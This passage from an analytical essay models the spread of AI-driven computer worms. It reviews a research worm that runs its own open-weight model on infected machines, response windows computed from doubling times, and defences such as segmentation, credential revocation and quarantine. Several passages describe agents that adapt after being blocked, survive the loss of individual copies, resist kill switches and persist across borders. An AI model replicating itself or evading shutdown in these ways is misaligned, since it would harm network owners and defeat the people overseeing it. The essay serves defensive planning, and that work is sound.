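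The worm did not discover any of these flaws, and the published information it received about the Linux ones included exploit instructions. The test therefore shows that a small model can follow recent instructions, which is much easier than working out an attack from a patch. Three machines are also a very small sample, however many attempts the worm made on each, and none had active defences.

The Linux flaws were also useful only to an attacker who already had limited access to the machine. A worm would first need another way in, and closing that entry point would have kept it out even without the new patch.

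Guan and colleagues argue that a worm could start using a new flaw within hours of its publication, before most organisations had installed a fix. Their test did not measure how quickly a worm could do this. They posted the study on 2 June, so some of the information could have been weeks old when the worm received it. The worm would also need a way to obtain new information after its release, and somebody would have to publish that information.

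Even so, the result undermines the two-factor model's assumption that the number of susceptible machines can only fall. That assumption holds when the worm's methods never change and people keep patching, but if a worm can learn about new flaws, patched machines can become susceptible again.

The number of flaws open at any moment is roughly the number that arrive per day multiplied by the days each stays open. According to Verizon, the typical organisation had to patch 11 flaws from CISA's catalogue in one year and about 16 the next. If each took 32 days to fix in the first year and 43 in the second, the average number open at once rose from about one to about two. The real number is probably higher, because organisations never finished fixing most of them. A worm that could use any flaw in the catalogue would therefore usually find at least one open somewhere in a typical organisation,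 though not on every machine.

### "You can't patch your way out of it"

In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Tom Vazdar, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, argued that an AI worm does not depend on one type of vulnerability, so if someone patches one hole, it will find another.

That is true only if the machine has another vulnerability. The experiment by Guan and colleagues did not test what happens after the first one is patched, because nobody patched anything during the runs. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University told Live Science that the test network was "target-rich" and that the experiment did not show the worm would work reliably against a normally defended company.

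Simple arithmetic supports a milder version of Vazdar's point. Suppose each machine has three weaknesses, and owners close each one 90% of the time. A traditional worm that uses one of them can infect 10% of machines. A worm that can use all three can infect 27%, because the chance that all three are closed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The real difference is probably smaller, since owners who fix one problem tend to fix the others. Patching still helps in this example, but each patch fully protects fewer machines.

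Many weaknesses also have no patch, and the worm did about as well against those as against documented software flaws. Many machines on its test network would therefore have remained susceptible even if fully patched. Someone has to fix these weaknesses by changing a default password, restricting an exposed service or correcting an organisation's own web application. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University recommends strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, as well as prompt patching.

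Organisations may also not know they have these problems. In the ENISA survey, 30% had not done a security assessment in the past year. A missing patch is fairly easy to detect because software has version numbers, but organisations usually have to look for badly configured servers to find them.

Patching is still worthwhile. Information Security Buzz reports that, in Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and by misusing login details in 13%. Halstead and Righetti also attribute the decline in worm attacks after 2005 to better security.

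### AI also finds flaws for defenders

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Halstead and Righetti describe a two-week project in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser. Fourteen were serious, about a fifth as many serious flaws as Firefox developers had fixed in the previous year. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic initially gave about 150 vetted organisations access to the model so they could begin repairs.

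AI can also help write patches, but Halstead and Righetti think it will help less with getting them installed. A company may need to test an update, schedule downtime or replace a device whose maker no longer supports it. Finding more flaws could even make delays worse at first, since each discovery adds to the number of patches for organisations to install.

Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic tested Mythos on 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, and it produced a demonstration exploit for 18 of them. The first was ready 31 minutes after the patch was released. If other models can do the same, owners could have hours instead of days to install a fix safely.

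Halstead and Righetti conclude that a more capable AI model will probably increase the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months after its release, while people are still installing patches. The longer-term effect is less certain. Software companies can use AI to check new products before selling them, and attackers have no equivalent advantage. Since major products get a large update about once a year, defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months.

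Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair weaknesses. Such an agent could look for bad settings as well as missing patches, which would address much of what ordinary patching misses. They also call for tools that automatically check whether a patch works, because organisations delay patching partly for fear of breaking something. The study did not test either proposal.

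### GovAI's survey and its forecasts

Patching should work about as well against the conventional worms that Halstead and Righetti study as it did against Code Red, so the main question is how many people could use AI to build such a worm.

They think the hardest part is what they call an elite exploit, which must spread without anyone clicking on anything, give the attacker extensive control and work against software on more than 10 million systems. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

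Survey respondents considered a scenario in which, by the end of 2025, an AI model that anyone could download and that had no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the chance without the AI advance. The median forecaster gave a 15% chance, a threefold increase.

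These figures assume an advance that had not happened by the end of 2025, so they are not forecasts for the real 2026. The respondents' estimates of total damage are also doubtful. Even without further AI progress, the median expert expected about $15 billion in damage a year and the median forecaster about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti call those baselines implausible because the historical average is closer to $1 billion. The relative increases may be more useful than the dollar amounts, but they are still rough because there were so few respondents.

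Respondents also estimated when AI would reach this level. The study's summary gives medians of 2031 for experts and 2029 for forecasters, but a later section gives 2032 and 2030. Both pairs now look conservative. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. Mythos, announced only a few months after the survey ended, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

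Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely downloadable version of Mythos without safeguards would meet their standard. They do not say that Mythos itself met it. None of the exploits they reviewed had every feature of an elite one, and Anthropic's own experts had run the tests with large computing budgets.

The survey also covered a policy that would give selected defenders the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The four months was part of the proposal, not an estimate of how long defenders need. The median respondent in each group thought the policy would reduce the risk compared with an immediate open release, but several respondents doubted that four months was enough.

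Those doubts seem reasonable. If a typical organisation takes 43 days to install a fix everywhere, software companies would have about 11 weeks to find the flaws and write the patches. Organisations that take more than three months would need the patches within the first month. The companies in the proposal, such as Microsoft and Apple, could fix their own products in that time, but they could not correct a weak password or a badly configured server at another company.

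## How long would defenders have once an outbreak began?

If an AI worm doubled every two or three days, defenders would have three to four weeks after noticing it before it grew a thousandfold. The same growth would have taken the Slammer worm about a minute and a half. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the worm early, and organisations often take two weeks or more to notice an intruder.

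### Counting doublings

The response window is the time between detecting an outbreak and its reaching a size that defenders want to prevent. While growth is exponential, it is

W = D × log₂(M / n)

Here D is the doubling time, n is the number of infected machines at detection, and M is the number that defenders want to keep the outbreak from reaching. The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from n to M. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024.

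| Worm | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | About 6 hours |
| Hypothetical AI worm | 2 to 3 days | 20 to 30 days |

The published doubling times used here for Slammer and Code Red are probably too long. The underlying infection rates imply doubling times of 5.9 seconds for Slammer and 23 minutes for Code Red, which would shorten defenders' windows to about a minute and a little under four hours.

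The last row is only an illustration. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of "days" for a worm that runs on household devices, but nobody has measured one.

Detecting an outbreak at half the size gives defenders one more doubling time to respond, so early detection helps much more against a slow worm. The gain would have been 8.5 seconds against Slammer, but it would be 2.5 days against a worm that doubles every 2.5 days.

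The formula describes an average outbreak, but some outbreaks grow faster early on by chance. If each infected machine infects others at random at a steady average rate, about one outbreak in 20 will be at least three times the average size at any given point early on. An outbreak three times the average size is about 1.6 doublings ahead of the average, or four days if the doubling time is two and a half days.

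The formula doesn't hold for linear growth, where the window depends on the difference between the two sizes, not their ratio. At the early pace on the 33-machine test network, about 3.3 machines a day, an outbreak would take three and a half days to grow from 4 machines to 16, and about 300 days to grow from 1 to 1,000. Defenders may not have 300 days, since the growth may have been linear only because of the test conditions.

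### How fast and how widely filters had to act

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated what it would have taken to contain Code Red. The researchers thought patching was too slow to help during an outbreak. In 2001 most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw that Code Red used, and thousands still had not fixed it after six weeks. The researchers instead studied how quickly network equipment that blocks a worm's traffic would have to act, and how much of the internet it would have to cover.

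Researchers simulated two ways to contain a worm. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines on a list of known infections. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains a pattern typical of the worm, whichever machine sent it. In the first simulations, every machine on the internet used the method being tested and was notified of each infection after the same delay, called the reaction time. The goal was to limit the worm to 1% of 360,000 vulnerable machines for 24 hours in at least 95 out of 100 outbreaks.

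Address blocking achieved this with a reaction time of less than 20 minutes. Content filtering could take up to two hours.

The difference arises because content filtering has to start only once. The first infection is enough to identify the worm's pattern, and when the filters come on, the contact rate drops to zero for every copy. Address blocking has to start again for each newly infected machine, which can spread the worm until its address is on the blocklist.

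In an epidemic model, address blocking works like removal. If each infected machine infects K others per hour and the reaction time is r hours, the reproduction number is K × r. The simulated worm tried 10 addresses per second, which gives a K of about 3 per hour, so the reproduction number reaches 1 at a reaction time of 20 minutes. This matches the reaction time at which address blocking stopped working in the simulation.

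Moore and colleagues write that address blocking with any longer reaction time would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine. That seems too pessimistic for reaction times just above the limit. With a 30-minute reaction time, the reproduction number is 1.5, and the worm would stop after infecting a little under 60% of vulnerable machines, according to the standard equation for an outbreak's final size. With a two-hour reaction time, the reproduction number is 6, and nearly all of them would be infected.

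Faster worms left defenders much less time. Against a worm that tried 100 addresses per second, address blocking had to take effect within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses per second, even content filtering had to take effect within 2 minutes.

The researchers then dropped the assumption that everybody takes part. They used a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet in July 2001 and assumed a two-hour reaction time for content filtering. When 75% of networks filtered traffic at their customers' connections to the internet, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything they carried, it reached less than 5%. Large providers carry other networks' traffic as well as their own, so the top ten alone covered almost 90% of the paths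 between vulnerable machines.

Fast worms could spread through even small gaps in filtering. Filtering by the top 100 providers left about 1% of the paths between machines open. (The paper's text gives 0.3%, but its table lists that figure for paths between networks.) A worm that tried 100 addresses per second could still reach 18% of machines within a day, however quickly the filters reacted. Without filters, such a worm would have a K of about 30 per hour. Blocking 99% of its attempts would reduce K to about 0.3 per hour, still enough to double the number of infected machines roughly every two hours.

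### What would still apply to a slower worm?

A worm that doubled every two and a half days would give defenders much more time to react. Each infected machine would infect another about every 3.6 days, so isolating machines within 3.6 days of infection would keep the reproduction number below 1. People could do that by hand, whereas isolating each machine within 20 minutes would require automation.

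Patching would also help during the outbreak, at least for flaws that have a patch. Most owners took 16 days to fix the Code Red flaw, and in that time an agent outbreak would grow from 50 machines to about 4,000. Code Red, by contrast, infected almost everything it could reach in less than a day.

Content filtering might lose its advantage against an adaptive worm. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm looked different on every machine, filters would need a new pattern for each one, and content filtering would do no better than address blocking. With an adaptive worm, defenders may learn little from one infection about what the next will look like. They would then have 3.6 days to respond to each infected machine, instead of three weeks to set up one filter.

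Some behaviour might stay the same from one infection to the next, as it did in Guan and colleagues' experiment, but they warn that defenders can't expect every AI worm to be so consistent.

Filtering by large internet providers would also help less. Code Red tried random addresses, so most of its attempts crossed the internet. A worm that spread mainly inside organisations would rarely send an attack through a large provider, and only an organisation's own equipment could block the attacks that stayed inside it. Moore and colleagues treat a preference for nearby machines as equivalent to a higher contact rate, which is reasonable for estimating speed but doesn't account for who can see the traffic.

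A slow outbreak can still move quickly within each organisation. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. Twenty-nine seconds after the organisation's defences blocked an AI agent's first attempt, the agent switched to another approach. Seventeen minutes later it had stolen data that could help it log in to other accounts. The attacker behind it got into at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. CrowdStrike doesn't describe the agent as a worm, but a copy of a worm could act just as fast on its first target and then take days to find the next one.

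CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time, a popular measure of how long an intruder takes to move beyond the first machine. Columbus lists six possible replacements, including the time defenders take to revoke an agent's access. Revocation time would be useful in an epidemic model because it is closely related to the removal rate, and an organisation can measure its own in a drill. Breakout time instead gives some information about the contact rate, which defenders know little about in advance.

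### Would anyone notice?

In cases investigated by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security company, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases in which North Korean IT workers got jobs under false pretences. Intruders who used the BRICKSTORM malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

Mandiant (2026) says the increase to 14 days was largely due to intruders who stayed on "edge" devices, such as the routers that connect an organisation to the internet. These devices, like the household devices that Zhou and Freeman are concerned about, usually can't run standard monitoring software.

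If each infected machine kept spreading the hypothetical worm for 14 days before anyone isolated it, the reproduction number would be about 4, and the outbreak would keep growing even if defenders eventually found and cleaned every infected machine. With that delay, the reproduction number would fall below 1 only if the number of infected machines took about ten days or more to double.

Only one victim has to notice an outbreak for a wider response to begin. Suppose that each infected machine belongs to a different organisation, that each organisation has the same chance of noticing every day, and that half would notice within 14 days of infection. If the outbreak doubles every two and a half days, there is an even chance that at least one organisation will notice by day 6, when about five are infected. Defenders would then have 19 days before the worm reached 1,000 organisations. If the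 median delay were 122 days, as it is for espionage, the first detection would typically come around day 13, with about 35 organisations infected and 12 days left.

This calculation is probably too optimistic. It assumes that organisations notice the worm independently of one another, but a worm that spread only among unmonitored devices might escape everyone's attention because nobody was watching those devices. The first organisation to find the worm would also have to recognise it as a worm, when one infected server may look like an ordinary break-in, and then tell others.

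Organisations often learn of an intrusion from outsiders. They found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. Outside detection may help during an outbreak, because a security company or government agency that sees several victims is more likely to recognise a pattern.

Attackers have also shortened the time between a minor infection and a serious one. Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and handing access to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's software during the break-in. Google Cloud therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. This would also be good advice against a worm, since an early copy might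 trigger only a routine alert.

Slow detection also makes cleanup harder. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so one that finds an intruder after 400 days can't see how the intruder got in. In an outbreak, investigators would need those logs to trace which machine infected which and to find copies still running. On the 33-machine network, a single copy the researchers had missed started a second wave.

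### What each defence changes

Most of the proposed defences lower the contact rate, reduce the number of susceptible hosts or raise the removal rate. All of them cause problems when they act on a false alarm or block something legitimate.

| Defence | What it changes in the model | Cost when it misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating network segments | Lowers the contact rate between segments | Cuts people off from systems they need |
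| Revoking passwords and other credentials | Reduces the number of susceptible hosts | Locks out staff and automated services |
| Watching for unexpected model use and heavy computation | Raises the removal rate by shortening the detection delay | Wastes investigators' time |
| Isolating suspect machines automatically | Raises the removal rate | Takes healthy machines offline |

**Isolating segments** is the only one of the four that can slow an outbreak before anyone knows about it, if the barriers are already in place. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every access request, even those from inside the network. Google Cloud suggests starting with the systems that control many other machines, and keeping backups separate from the system that manages employees' logins. Permanent barriers make everyday work a little less convenient, but adding new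 ones in an emergency is likely to be more disruptive because nobody has had time to find out which connections the business depends on.

**Revoking credentials** protects machines that the worm can enter only with a stolen password, which was the planned way into five machines on the 33-machine network. Revoking them doesn't remove copies of the worm that are already running. Organisations also need to cancel the tokens that keep people and programs logged in. Google Cloud reports that attackers now collect long-lasting tokens, sometimes from an outside software supplier, and use them to get into the systems of the supplier's customers.

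**Watching for unexpected model use** could reveal an adaptive worm, because the worm needs a language model. The worm that Guan and colleagues built didn't try to conceal the computing power it used. A server that suddenly started running a language model for the first time would be worth investigating. Simpler malware already uses AI. Google Cloud describes a program called QUIETVAULT that checks a machine for AI tools the owner has installed and uses them to search for files. Because those tools are legitimate, defenders would have to notice that something unusual was using them.

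False alarms could be a serious problem because so many people now use AI at work. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 machines and wrongly flags one in 1,000 each day, or ten machines. If five other machines have the worm and the monitoring flags all of them, two thirds of that day's alarms are still false. A security team could probably check all 15 flagged machines in a day. But if the company isolated every flagged machine automatically, it would take ten healthy machines offline every day, even when there was no worm.

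Automated isolation is therefore harder to justify for a slow worm than for a fast one. Nothing else could have stopped Slammer, but with 3.6 days to isolate each machine, a person usually has time to check first. A company could reserve automatic isolation for machines it can easily do without and have a person decide about others, such as those holding a hospital's patient records. Guan and colleagues expect the response window to shrink, and if faster hardware and better models cut the doubling time to a few hours, people would no longer have time to check.

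Moore and colleagues found a similar trade-off between address blocking and content filtering. Mistakenly blocking an address can cut an uninfected machine off from everyone who uses the blocklist. Content filtering rarely blocks legitimate traffic if the pattern is well chosen. An adaptive worm could force defenders to rely more on address blocking, which does more damage when it goes wrong.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. In a model, these defensive agents would raise the removal rate, perhaps even on machines that nobody is looking after. The idea is untested and has drawbacks. A defensive agent that entered machines without permission would itself be an intruder, and a mistake in its instructions could affect many organisations at once.

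### Why there may be no off switch

WannaCry stopped because of an error by its creators. Each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. When a security researcher registered the address, new copies stopped spreading wherever they could reach it. In the model, this cut the contact rate to nearly zero around the world without anyone patching or cleaning a machine. Registering the address did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

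Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion in damage, at least ten times as much as either real worm did. The difference suggests that luck can greatly affect how much damage a worm does, but it doesn't measure the effect of WannaCry's kill switch alone, because the estimate also allows for other changes to the worms.

Defenders can't plan on finding a similar error in an AI worm. A deliberate kill switch might not be reliable either, because an adaptive worm can change its own code. Guan and colleagues recommend that laboratories have outside experts review their safeguards, including kill switches, before running similar experiments. Such reviews reduce the chance of an accidental release but don't help against a worm built by someone else.

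If a worm relied on a commercial model, the company that runs the model could cut off its access, but no company could do this to a worm that brings its own open-weight model. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that any infected machine with a suitable processor could run the model for other copies, and removing one of these machines leaves the others working.

Some machines matter more than others. Only five of the 33 machines on their network stood in for ones with processors suitable for running a model. On a real network like that, isolating those few would leave the remaining copies without a model, unless they could reach one elsewhere. The copies would still be in place, but their contact rate would fall to zero. Defenders who can't isolate everything at once should probably start with the machines that have powerful processors. This would not work against the kind of worm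 Zhou and Freeman describe, in which groups of cheap devices could run a model together.

### Who would coordinate a response?

No single organisation has the authority to stop a worm in every country. In the Palisade Research experiment, a chain of AI agents left working copies in four countries. The Decoder reports that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in the same region, but that the researchers said shutting it down would be a "jurisdictional nightmare". For example, the US agency CISA can order federal agencies to act, but it can't order a company in Finland to disconnect a server.

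Internet providers can act on far more machines than a government agency can. *Internet Quarantines* (2010) discusses a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft, modeled on public health, for providers to cut infected computers off from the internet, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Some private networks already limited access for computers that lacked current patches and antivirus software.

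This kind of quarantine might suit household devices well, since owners are unlikely to notice an infection and the provider can see the devices' traffic. It would raise the removal rate for machines that would otherwise stay infected indefinitely. But cleaning a customer's TV box is much harder than disconnecting it, and a false alarm could cut off a household's internet access. Checking for missing patches would also overlook a device whose only weakness was its factory password.

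Internet providers would have to work together to contain an outbreak. Simulations by Moore and colleagues suggest that a few dozen large providers could have contained Code Red if they had all used the same filter within two hours. In 2001, individual networks instead blocked the worm by hand, which gave them some protection but did not stop the outbreak. The researchers doubted that organisations trusted one another enough to let a central authority install security updates for everyone.

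Guan and colleagues call for coordinated action because no single company controls an AI worm's model, its hardware and the software around it. They informed the Canadian government before publishing their study and invited other governments to contact them, but they don't propose a body to lead the response. The work would probably fall to an informal group of internet providers, security companies and national agencies. With a doubling time of two and a half days, such a group would have time to organise, but not to wait for slow legal procedures. If a foreign court took two weeks to act, the outbreak could grow almost fiftyfold in that time.
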